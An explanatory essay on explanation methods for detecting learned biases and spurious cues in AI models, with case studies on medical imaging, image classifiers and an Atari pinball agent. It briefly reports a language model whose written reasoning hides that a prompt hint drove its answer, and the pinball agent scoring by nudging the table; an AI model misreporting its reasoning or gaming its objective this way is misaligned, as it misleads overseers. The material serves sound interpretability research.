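# Explanation methods as a tool for finding unwanted biases in AI models, and why they are only a partial solution

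## Learned biases and the methods that explain a model's decisions

Explanation methods are techniques that show people what an artificial intelligence (AI) model's decision depended on. People need them because modern models learn from examples. A neural network, the most common kind, turns an input such as an X-ray or a loan application into an output using millions or billions of numbers called parameters. A training program adjusts these parameters until the outputs fit the examples. No engineer writes the resulting decision rule, and no one can simply read it off the parameters. A network may pick up biases that its makers would reject if they knew of them, and researchers often propose explanation methods for finding these biases.

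### Two senses of bias

The word "bias" has a descriptive and a normative sense. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, start from the descriptive sense and follow the philosopher Thomas Kelly in treating a bias as a departure from some symmetry that matters in the context. A coin that lands heads 60 times in 100 is biased in this sense, though this is unfair to nobody. In the normative sense, bias means unfairness, and either kind can occur without the other. A model of breast cancer risk should give weight to a patient's sex, even though this means treating men and women differently. Conversely, statistically sound data can still lead to unfair decisions. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024), which adopts Danks and London's distinction between statistical, legal and moral bias, notes that an accurate sample of an unequal society passes the inequality on to the model.

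A learned bias is a systematic dependence of a model's decisions on some feature, acquired in training. It is unwanted when that feature should not count for the task, so judging it requires knowing the task. For example, a model that diagnoses pneumonia should not use the small metal tag that appears on some hospitals' X-rays, but a program that sorts a mixed archive by hospital of origin could reasonably rely on the tag alone. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that, in image data, whether a characteristic is an artefact or a harmless feature often depends on expert knowledge and on what people expect of the model. An explanation method can therefore at most reveal the dependence, and a person has to judge whether it is unwanted.

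A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Models that give right answers by relying on one show Clever Hans behaviour, named after a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, until a 1907 investigation found that it was reading its questioner's body language. The best-known modern counterpart is an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs. A proxy is a permitted feature, such as a postcode, that carries information about a protected one, such as ethnicity. A model that relies on a spurious cue such as a hospital tag will fail once the tags change. A proxy such as a postcode may keep predicting loan defaults for decades, but it lets ethnicity influence a decision that the law or the lender meant to keep it out of.

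### Why a good test score can hide a spurious cue

Developers normally set aside a random part of the examples before training and measure how often the model is right on this held-out data. This test can detect a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but it can't detect one that relies on a spurious cue found throughout the collection, because the cue appears in the held-out data too.

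Suppose hospital A takes the severe patients, and 90 percent of its scans show pneumonia, compared with 10 percent at hospital B. The test set has 500 scans from each hospital, and the training data have the same make-up. One model uses only the hospital's tag and outputs "pneumonia" for every scan from A and "no pneumonia" for every scan from B. Another model bases its output on the lungs and is right for 88 percent of patients, regardless of their hospital or whether they have pneumonia.

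| Scans in the test set | Number | Tag reader correct | Lung reader correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, pneumonia | 450 | 450 | 396 |
| Hospital A, no pneumonia | 50 | 0 | 44 |
| Hospital B, pneumonia | 50 | 0 | 44 |
| Hospital B, no pneumonia | 450 | 450 | 396 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 880 |

The model that reads the tag scores 90 percent accuracy on the test and the model that reads the lungs scores 88, so a developer who goes by the test score will put the tag-reading model into service. If the hospitals later divide their patients evenly, so that half the scans from each show pneumonia, the tag-reading model's accuracy will drop to 50 percent, no better than chance, while the lung-reading model's will stay at 88.

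Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, produced the effect by training a network on pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. All three rules give the same answers on a test set with the same layout. The network had learned location, and it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes. They also warn that larger datasets of the same kind contain the same shortcuts. Large models that handle both images and text have this problem too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) catalogues 124 spurious correlations that mislead them; for example, they mistake a person walking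 with ski poles for someone skiing.

Developers also use held-out data to choose between versions of a model. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that these validation data often contain the cue as well. Accuracy then stays high through selection and final testing, and drops only once the model is in use.

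### Readable models, post hoc explanations and faithfulness

One way to look for learned biases is to inspect the model's decision rule. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, count linear models and shallow decision trees as directly readable. For example, in a model that computes 2a + 3b from features a and b, b has the larger weight. Deep networks are hard to read directly because they pass the input through many non-linear layers, so people use post hoc methods, which they apply after the model is trained.

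Some researchers, most prominently Cynthia Rudin, argue that high-stakes decisions call for models that are readable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reply that the claim that a model is readable by design needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, the weights a language network uses to combine information from different words. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect how the network decides.

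The weights may not be a faithful explanation. An explanation is faithful if it matches what drove the model's decision, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and they suggest that this may be the worst case. They also reject asking people to judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who knew how the model decided would not need the explanation. In a search for biases, a faithful explanation can be less plausible than an unfaithful one. A faithful heatmap for the tag reader highlights the tag and looks absurd to a radiologist, who would find an incorrect heatmap of the lungs more convincing.

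Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing the model's input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the two usual checks for text. Comprehensiveness tests whether the model's confidence falls when the words that the explanation ranks highest are deleted, and sufficiency tests whether the prediction stays the same when only those words are kept. In both checks, removing words may make the text so unlike ordinary input that the model reacts to the damage. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass every such test, and want researchers to report how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

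### Feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. The scores can be shown as a heatmap over an image or as highlighted words in a text. Perturbation methods delete or mask one part at a time and record how much the output changes. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel or word, which requires access to the model's internals. LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", creates many variants of one input, collects the model's outputs for them, and fits a simple model, typically a linear one, to those outputs, giving the most weight to the variants nearest to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the scores.

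Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among the people who earned it. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain them with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. An employee's share is the average rise in profit when he or she joins the others, taken over all the groups that might already be there. With features in place of employees and the model's output in place of profit, the score of feature i is

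$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here D is the set of all features and |D| is their number. The sum runs over every group S of features that does not contain i, including the empty group. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and neutral values, such as averages, replace the others. The square bracket is therefore how much adding feature i to S changes the output. The fraction is the weight of S, which equals the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features are put in random order. The exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1).

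Suppose a model computes f = 2a + 3b, where a averages 1 and b averages 0. When neither feature is known, the output is 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2. For the input a = 2, b = 1, the output is 7. If only a is known, the output is 4, and if only b is known, it is 5. Feature a therefore adds 2 when it comes first (from 2 to 4) and 2 when it comes second (from 5 to 7). Each order has weight one half, so a scores 2. Feature b adds 3 in either order, so it scores 3. The two scores add up to 5, the difference between the output when neither feature is known and the output when both are.

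For a linear model like this one, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives a shortcut: each feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, here 2 × (2 − 1) and 3 × (1 − 0). In other models, the order in which features are added matters. If a model outputs 10 when two conditions hold together and 0 otherwise, the condition added second gets the full 10, and averaging over both orders gives each condition a score of 5. Lundberg and Lee also showed that, among explanations that add up feature scores, only Shapley values have three properties together: the scores add up to the output, a feature missing from the input gets a score of zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

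That proof doesn't specify what value should replace an unknown feature, and the choice can determine whether a bias shows. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with zero as the replacement value for each. If the programmer codes men as 0, a man's gender gets a score of 0, as though it had played no part, but in an equivalent model that codes men as 1, the same man's gender gets −10. Using averages instead removes this discrepancy but introduces a person who is half male and half female. Other replacement methods can give credit to a feature the model never uses if it is correlated with one the model does use. The scores also take a lot of computation, since 20 features form more than a million groups, and practical tools only estimate them.

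### Concepts and training examples

A heatmap shows where in a picture the evidence lies, but the viewer has to work out what about that place mattered. Concept-based explanations measure how far a decision depends on an idea that people have named. The standard method is TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017). To find out whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, a user collects pictures of striped things (about 30 were enough for some concepts) and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activity in one of its layers. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of recordings, and takes the direction at right angles to its boundary as the "stripes" direction. The result is the fraction of zebra pictures for which a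 small push of the activity in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra".

Any set of pictures yields a direction, even if that direction is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and discard a concept if its results do not differ reliably from 0.5. The user must still think of the concept beforehand, which Anders and colleagues consider the main limit of such methods for finding unknown biases. Attributions for single inputs do not require the user to guess a concept, but someone has to look through thousands of heatmaps and notice what is odd.

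Other methods trace a decision back to the training examples behind it. The direct way is to remove one example, train the model again and see what changes, but this takes too much computation to repeat for every example in a large dataset. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains how influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. They calculate how the finished model's parameters would shift if one training example counted very slightly more, and how that shift would change the model's error on the case in question. An example is harmful for that case if the error would rise and helpful if it would fall. *Concept Influence* (2026) sets up the calculation for language models, where it can estimate an example's effect on a whole behaviour.

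The derivation assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the parameters. Deep networks seldom reach one, and Zhu and Cangelosi cite studies in which the estimates disagreed with actual retraining. The output is also a list of examples without reasons. If the tag reader misdiagnosed a healthy patient from hospital A, the list would presumably consist of pneumonia scans from hospital A, and the user would have to spot the tag.

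### Sparse autoencoders and written reasoning

A single unit inside a large language model often responds to many unrelated things, so examining the units one by one reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to re-express the model's activity in more readable pieces. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. An encoder turns the activity at a middle layer into a much longer list of numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original activity from that list. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilding and large entries in the list, and the second penalty pushes most entries to zero. Each entry is a "feature", which here means a direction in the model's internal activity and no longer a part of the input. Researchers name each feature by reading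 the texts that activate it most.

The largest of their autoencoders had about 34 million such features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). The features included ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, for errors in code, and for bias, from open slurs to subtler forms. When the researchers turned such features up or down, the model's outputs changed accordingly. The reconstructions captured at least 65 percent of the variation in the activity, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained, and about 65 percent of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues call the set of features incomplete and caution that a feature for deception does not show that the model deceives. Likewise, a feature that responds to prejudice does not show that the model is prejudiced, because a model needs such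 a feature just to recognise a slur.

A language model can also give an account of its decision in words, by writing out its reasoning before its answer. This reasoning is called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, or 13 cm, and that the perimeter is therefore 30 cm. The model generates its answer from text that includes these steps, so they can be part of what causes the answer, but they may not be. If the prompt also contains the false hint that the three sides add up to 32 cm, the model may write the same derivation, end it with 32, and never mention the hint. Barez and colleagues therefore require that the steps of a faithful chain of thought make a difference to the answer, that the answer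 depend on them, and that the text disclose every critical cause. They also ask for sound reasoning, but less strictly, since a model may really have reasoned badly. They conclude that a chain of thought needs separate verification before anyone treats it as an explanation.

### Testing behaviour instead

An auditor can also test for bias without explaining how a model works. A paired-input test changes one feature of an input and checks whether the decision changes. For the invented pneumonia models, the auditor could erase the tag from a scan, or replace it with the other hospital's, and run the scan again. Only the output of the model that reads the tag would flip. This test is a black-box tool, meaning that it uses only a model's inputs and outputs. LIME and the simpler perturbation methods are also black-box tools. Sparse autoencoders, concept directions and gradients are white-box tools,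 which read or change a model's internal activity.

The auditor has to suspect the tag before testing for it, and some recent work tries to automate that first step. In *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, a language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but should not matter. It also writes a short piece of code for each pattern to check whether a text contains it. A different language model then writes edited versions of texts for the paired comparison.

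Auditors can also compare error rates between groups. Waters and Honenberger mention two common measures, the false-positive rate (the share of healthy people whom the model classifies as ill) and the false-negative rate (the share of ill people whom it classifies as healthy). In the table above, the tag reader's false-negative rate is 0 percent at hospital A and 100 percent at hospital B, a gap that its overall accuracy of 90 percent does not show. The lung reader's false-negative rate is 12 percent at both. Waters and Honenberger note that in many situations it is mathematically impossible to satisfy all the reasonable standards of equal treatment at once, so no model can be expected to pass every such comparison.

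Proxies are hard to identify with either kind of test. If a lender's model uses postcodes but not the ethnicity entered on the form, a paired-input test that changes only the ethnicity entry will show no difference in the model's decisions. A comparison between ethnic groups may well show a gap in error rates, but the error rates alone will not show whether postcodes or something else caused it.

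## Why explanations are seen as the main tool, and the cases behind that view

A developer who cannot trust the test score needs another way to find learned biases. Many researchers think explanation methods are the best way, and some consider them the only practical way to find biases that nobody has thought of. A short argument and a few much-cited cases support this view.

### The argument

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) starts from the problem that held-out test data share the flaws of the training data. It examines image classifiers and game-playing networks with excellent test scores, and finds that the scores did not distinguish sound strategies from ones that people would call cheating.

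A developer could split the score by group, as in the comparison of hospitals A and B above. This works only if someone has thought of the group and recorded who belongs to it, and such records are often missing. Rosen-Zvi, Kan-Tor and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on Bias in Biomedical AI*, searched the abstracts of 4,514 publications on genes, proteins and other molecular data, the kind developers use to train biomedical models. Only 2.7 percent mentioned the ancestry or ethnicity of the people studied. The true share must be higher, since the automatic search missed many mentions and the full papers may include details that the abstracts leave out.

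Paired-input tests have the same limit. A tester could in principle vary every property of the input instead of one suspected cue, but the number of combinations grows too fast. Thirty yes-or-no properties of a photograph, such as whether it has a border or a person in it, give more than a billion combinations. Lapuschkin and colleagues accept that testing behaviour is valid in theory, but consider it practically impossible to cover all the variations.

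The last step is to look at what the model uses. A heatmap scores every part of the image, so nobody has to list the suspicious features in advance. Samek and Müller argue that Clever Hans predictors are very hard to unmask while the model remains a black box, but that an explanation can, in the extreme case, expose one from a single test image. They expect explanations to become a regular part of training and validation. Both also co-authored the 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues, and they belong to a group of mostly Berlin-based researchers who developed some of the methods the two recommend. This is a reason to look closely at the experiments, though not an objection to the argument.

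Rich Caruana, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, came to a similar view through medicine. In *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) argues that a model trained on a million patients, with thousands of good clinical features and an excellent test score, is not safe to use unless a human expert can understand and edit it first. He thinks the same holds for biases of race, gender and social class, because he believes the problem is in the data and not in the learning algorithm.

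### How policy took it up

Samek and Müller also saw legal support for explanations in Articles 13, 14 and 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which they read as giving people a right to an explanation. If a bank's AI system rejected someone's loan application, that person could then ask why and check whether the decision complied with anti-discrimination law. Samek and Müller added that it was not yet clear how this would work in practice.

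Research funders and scientific academies took an interest too. Explainable AI has been a major research focus of DARPA, the American military's research agency, since 2016, according to *Explainability won't save AI*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings. The *AI and interpretability policy briefing* from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, lists several reasons for wanting AI systems that people can interpret, including safeguarding against bias, users' confidence and compliance with regulations.

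Finding biases was one of the hopes for explanation methods that worked out best in practice. A Brookings commentary describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used these methods, based on interviews with roughly 30 people. Most used the methods internally, to help their engineers run sanity checks and identify spurious correlations. Few managed to give useful explanations to customers or the public. The commentary concludes that explanations may be necessary for trust but are unlikely to be enough without testing, independent audits and someone who must act on the results. It gives the example of students in England who learned that an algorithm had set their exam grades partly by their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. They understood the bias well enough to protest against it, but understanding it did not correct their grades.

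### The objection that other tests exist

The argument may underrate behavioural tests. A developer can test a model at a new hospital and see its accuracy drop without having thought of tags. A developer can also test the data before training the final model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes such a test on collections of chest X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19. Each "detective" is a model that picks up one named property of an image, such as its sharpness. If the sharpness detective can separate the infected patients from the others, sharpness is correlated with the diagnosis in that collection, and a model could exploit it. The paper found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a collection made by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

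Defenders of explanations can correctly point out that each detective looks for a cue someone has already named, and that a new hospital may have the same cue as the old one. But explanations also need a person's insight, because someone has to recognise the cue on the heatmap, though this is usually easier than thinking of it beforehand. The case for explanations as the main tool therefore depends largely on people's ability to recognise a bad cue when they see it, and it is weaker when a bad cue looks harmless or doesn't show up.

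Rosen-Zvi and colleagues expect explanations to help reveal when a biomedical model relies on features that are unevenly spread across populations, but they say explanations alone cannot establish whether a bias is present. They also want shared benchmarks that measure performance for each population.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the oldest of the well-known cases, which comes from a large American project in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum of the patient's features. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher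 risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The researchers also tried a program that learned readable if-then rules. It was less accurate, but they noticed that one of its rules linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule reflected a true pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatics in danger. An ordinary held-out test could not have revealed the danger, because the asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care.

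The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. It knew several ways to repair them, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining them without asthmatics, but it rejected the networks because it could not tell what else they had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, the networks might have predicted a lower risk for them. The team instead chose logistic regression, where it could see and change the weight on asthma.

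In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features for each, using a newer kind of readable model. It computes the probability of death p from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

The left-hand side is the log odds of death, which the researchers use as a risk score. The constant β₀ sets the average risk. Each f<sub>j</sub> is a curve that gives the points a patient receives for one feature, such as age, and each f<sub>jk</sub> gives the points for a pair of features; the model uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. A score of −2.2 corresponds to a 10 percent risk of death. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least one point, and adding one point to that score raises the risk to 23 percent. Because the points add up, a doctor can inspect the model one graph at a time. The model was also slightly more accurate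 than random forests, a hard-to-read method that combines many decision trees, with an AUC of 0.857 compared with 0.846.

The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two others that the 1990s team had not recognised, even though it had chosen its final model for being readable. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but they call for further investigation before anyone edits these terms. In a 2017 talk, Caruana added heart disease as another example.

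Some graphs showed other oddities. Risk jumped at age 67, perhaps because retirement changed people's insurance or activity, and again at 86. It fell above 100, which the researchers attributed to the small number of patients that old. The heart rate graph was flat in the middle, which led them to discover that the data contained no recorded heart rates between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently considered these rates normal and entered zero.

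This case is good evidence for readable models, but not for post hoc explanations. Nobody inspected the inner workings of the 1990s neural networks, so the belief that they had learned the asthma rule is an inference, though a very plausible one. Caruana also notes that the unedited model would suit a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. It is wrong for a doctor deciding what care to give.

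### The source tag, the pinball table and the blue border

Lapuschkin and colleagues worked with models that nobody can read directly. Their explanation method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit divides the relevance it has received among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

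$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here R<sub>j</sub> is the relevance of unit j in one layer, and z<sub>ij</sub> is the contribution to it from unit i in the layer below. The sum in the denominator runs over all the units that feed into j. If a unit with relevance 6 received contributions of 2 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 4 back to the first and 2 to the second. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores of all the pixels add up to the output.

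The researchers applied LRP to two models trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patterns from all over the image as statistics. Both recognised horses very well. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they highlighted the lower left corner of certain photographs, where a small line of text named the source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this text. According to Samek and Müller, neither the organisers nor the participants of the competition that used this collection had noticed it for many years.

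The researchers then tested what the heatmaps suggested. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell considerably, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These paired-input tests make the case convincing because they do not depend on whether LRP is faithful, but the researchers knew what to cut and paste because of LRP. Samek and Müller list similar cases from the same period, including a classifier that recognised boats by the water around them and networks that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow.

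Another model was a network that played the video game Pinball on an old Atari console and scored higher than humans. Late in training, the heatmaps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers, the levers a player uses to hit the ball. Lapuschkin and colleagues watched the games and saw that the network moved the ball near a switch without using the flippers, then nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch and scored indefinitely. A real pinball machine ends the turn when someone shakes it too hard, but these nudges did not end the turn in the simulated one. The researchers note that the strategy is a rational way to score points.

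In these cases, people examined heatmaps one by one, which is too slow for large collections. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person needs to look at only a few from each.

1. The program computes an LRP heatmap for every image of a class, for example all the horses.
2. It shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size, which speeds up the comparison and makes it statistically more manageable.
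3. It links heatmaps that resemble each other and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. This is called spectral clustering.
4. It estimates how many clear groups there are from the eigenvalues, a list of numbers calculated from the table of links. A large jump between one eigenvalue and the next, an "eigengap", is a sign of well-separated groups.
5. A person inspects the groups and decides whether each stands for a sensible strategy. An optional plot places similar heatmaps near each other on a flat map.

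An example with four heatmaps shows why the jump matters. The first two resemble each other (a link of strength 1), as do the last two, and only a weak link of 0.1 connects the pairs. In the simplest version of the method, the eigenvalues are about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. The large jump after the first two, which are close to zero, indicates two groups. Without the weak link, the first two eigenvalues would both be exactly zero.

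SpRAy found four strategies that the Fisher vector classifier used to recognize images of horses. One detected a horse and rider, another detected hurdles and similar surroundings, and two relied on the source tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs. The tag strategy presumably split in two because the tag's position differs between the two formats once the heatmaps have the same shape. If so, a cue whose position varied freely between images would be harder to group with this method.

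SpRAy's clustering also exposed a cue used by the neural network, the model that had passed the test with the source tag. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, like the sky, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the type of padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had earlier looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this cue, even though they were experts searching for Clever Hans behaviour with a suitable method and the right heatmaps. The experiment does not show how many other cues remained undetected.

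### Models trained without labels

Developers often build classifiers on top of a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on a huge dataset without labels for the task at hand. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that such models also rely on spurious cues. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, points out that the flaw can spread to every specialised model built on the same foundation.

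Their first example used PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive scans all came from a collection on GitHub, and most of the negative ones came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The resulting classifier was 88.6 percent accurate with both classes weighted equally. It classified every NIH scan correctly but wrongly labelled 40 percent of the healthy scans from GitHub as positive.

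To find the reason, the researchers used an extension of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar. It scores pairs of regions, one from each image, rather than single pixels. PubMedCLIP rated two COVID-19 scans as similar because both had lettering on them. The model therefore had difficulty telling GitHub's healthy scans from its infected ones. Kauffmann and colleagues stress that the comparison by source required a record of where each scan came from, while the explanation did not. This directly supports the second step of the argument, though in their experiment both methods revealed the same problem.

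They found further cues in general-purpose image models, and measured the damage by changing the test images:

| Model | Task | Cue | Accuracy on original test | Accuracy on changed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Types of truck | Logo text | 85.0% | 80.5% (logo on every image) |
| SimCLR | Types of fish | People in the picture | 82.2% | 78.6% (only images with people) |
| Barlow Twins | Types of fish | People in the picture | 83.1% | 75.6% (only images with people) |

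An ordinary network trained with labels lost 0.6 percentage points on the trucks and 2.0 on the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues trace the difference to how each model learns. CLIP learns to match pictures from the internet with their accompanying text, and lettering inside a picture helps with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise when two cut-outs come from the same photograph, and a person in the middle is often enough for that. More data of the same kind would not remove these cues.

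Their last example is a simple program that finds faulty products by measuring how far a photograph differs from pictures of sound ones. Ordinary heatmaps, which show only where in the picture the evidence is, mostly highlighted the actual defects, with some unexplained relevance in the background. The researchers then also split the explanation by the fineness of the detail, and saw that much of this background relevance came from very fine detail that had nothing to do with the defects. When they switched to a better way of shrinking the photographs, which smooths such detail, the share of faulty products that the program missed rose from 4 to 26 percent.

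An earlier study of such programs, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020), tried to measure the problem. It subtracted the accuracy of the explanation, meaning how closely the heatmap matched the defect as marked by people, from the accuracy of detection, with both on a scale up to 100. One network scored 96.4 for detecting faulty toothbrushes, but the difference was 76.0, so its heatmaps barely matched the marked defects. The measure requires someone to have marked the right answer in every picture, which is rare outside research. A large difference may also mean that the explanation is unfaithful, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the number alone.

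### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks and examined what they had learned. As in the published work, all the infected patients' scans came from one source (408 images from GitHub) and all the others from another (112,120 images from the NIH). Any difference between the sources would therefore separate the two groups perfectly.

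The first evidence of trouble came from a behavioural test, in which the networks lost half of their predictive performance on scans from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked other possible reasons for the drop, but simpler models lost as much, and the loss remained when they counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in the scan. That left spurious cues as the best explanation, but the test did not show which cues the networks were using.

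The researchers used heatmaps to find features the model might be relying on. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on the scan, and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to make scans of healthy patients look infected and scans of infected patients look healthy. This network changed the lungs in ways that fit the disease, but it also added or removed the side markers and altered the borders.

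Finally, they edited the scans by hand. In one pair of images, they swapped the side markers of an infected and an uninfected patient. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the infected patient and rose by 13.85 for the uninfected one, whose odds were thus multiplied by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which generally had far smaller effects. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners of the scan, where they usually appeared in the infected group, also raised the predicted odds.

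Both sides can cite this case. Tests on data from new hospitals revealed the problem before anyone had looked at a heatmap, as the objection would predict. But DeGrave and colleagues also found that some cues carry over to other hospitals. Patient position differed between infected and healthy people in the Spanish data too, so some of the performance that remained there may also have been spurious. They conclude that external tests are not enough and that explanations should be a condition for clinical use. Their evidence supports the first conclusion more firmly than the second, because their full result needed the external test to reveal the problem, the explanations to suggest the cues, and the edits to confirm them.

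### Race in medical images

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) fits the argument least. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. The networks succeeded, with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms. The X-ray results held up on data from hospitals that were not in the training set.

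The researchers then tried to find out how the networks did it, starting with differences in the patients' bodies and health. Predictions from body-mass index alone reached an AUC of 0.55, and predictions from the diagnoses no more than 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together gave 0.65. When the researchers removed the information on bone density, which differs on average between Black and White patients, the networks still reached about 0.95.

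Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether the networks relied on a particular region of the image. Covering the regions that the heatmaps highlighted lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above. In most cases, the networks could predict race from one ninth of the image almost as well as from the whole. They could even predict race from images filtered so heavily that only fine detail remained and the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize them as X-rays. No region consistently informed the predictions, and the researchers describe the heatmaps as "non-contributory".

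Heatmaps show only where the evidence lies, and here it lay almost everywhere. If a diagnostic model used the same information, its heatmaps might well show plausible patches of lung, and a radiologist would have no reason to object. An auditor who compared error rates between racial groups could still notice a problem if the hospital had recorded race. Gichoya and colleagues therefore recommend audits of performance by race, sex and age. With PubMedCLIP, the explanation worked without records of where the scans came from, but here an auditor would need records of race, and the explanation adds nothing to them.

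These networks learned to predict race because the researchers trained them to, and a network that can recognise race need not use it for a diagnosis. The study did not establish new disparities, although earlier work had found that X-ray models more often wrongly classify Black and female patients as healthy. The result also may not extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* used ultrasound videos of the heart. Its models predicted age and sex accurately but race much less well, and their limited success with race seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between the groups.

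### A record of successes

These cases show that explanations can help people find biases that test scores don't reveal, including some that nobody had suspected. They don't show how often this happens, because teams publish the biases they find, such as the horse tag, but can't report the ones they miss. Ten published finds could come from examining twelve models or a thousand.

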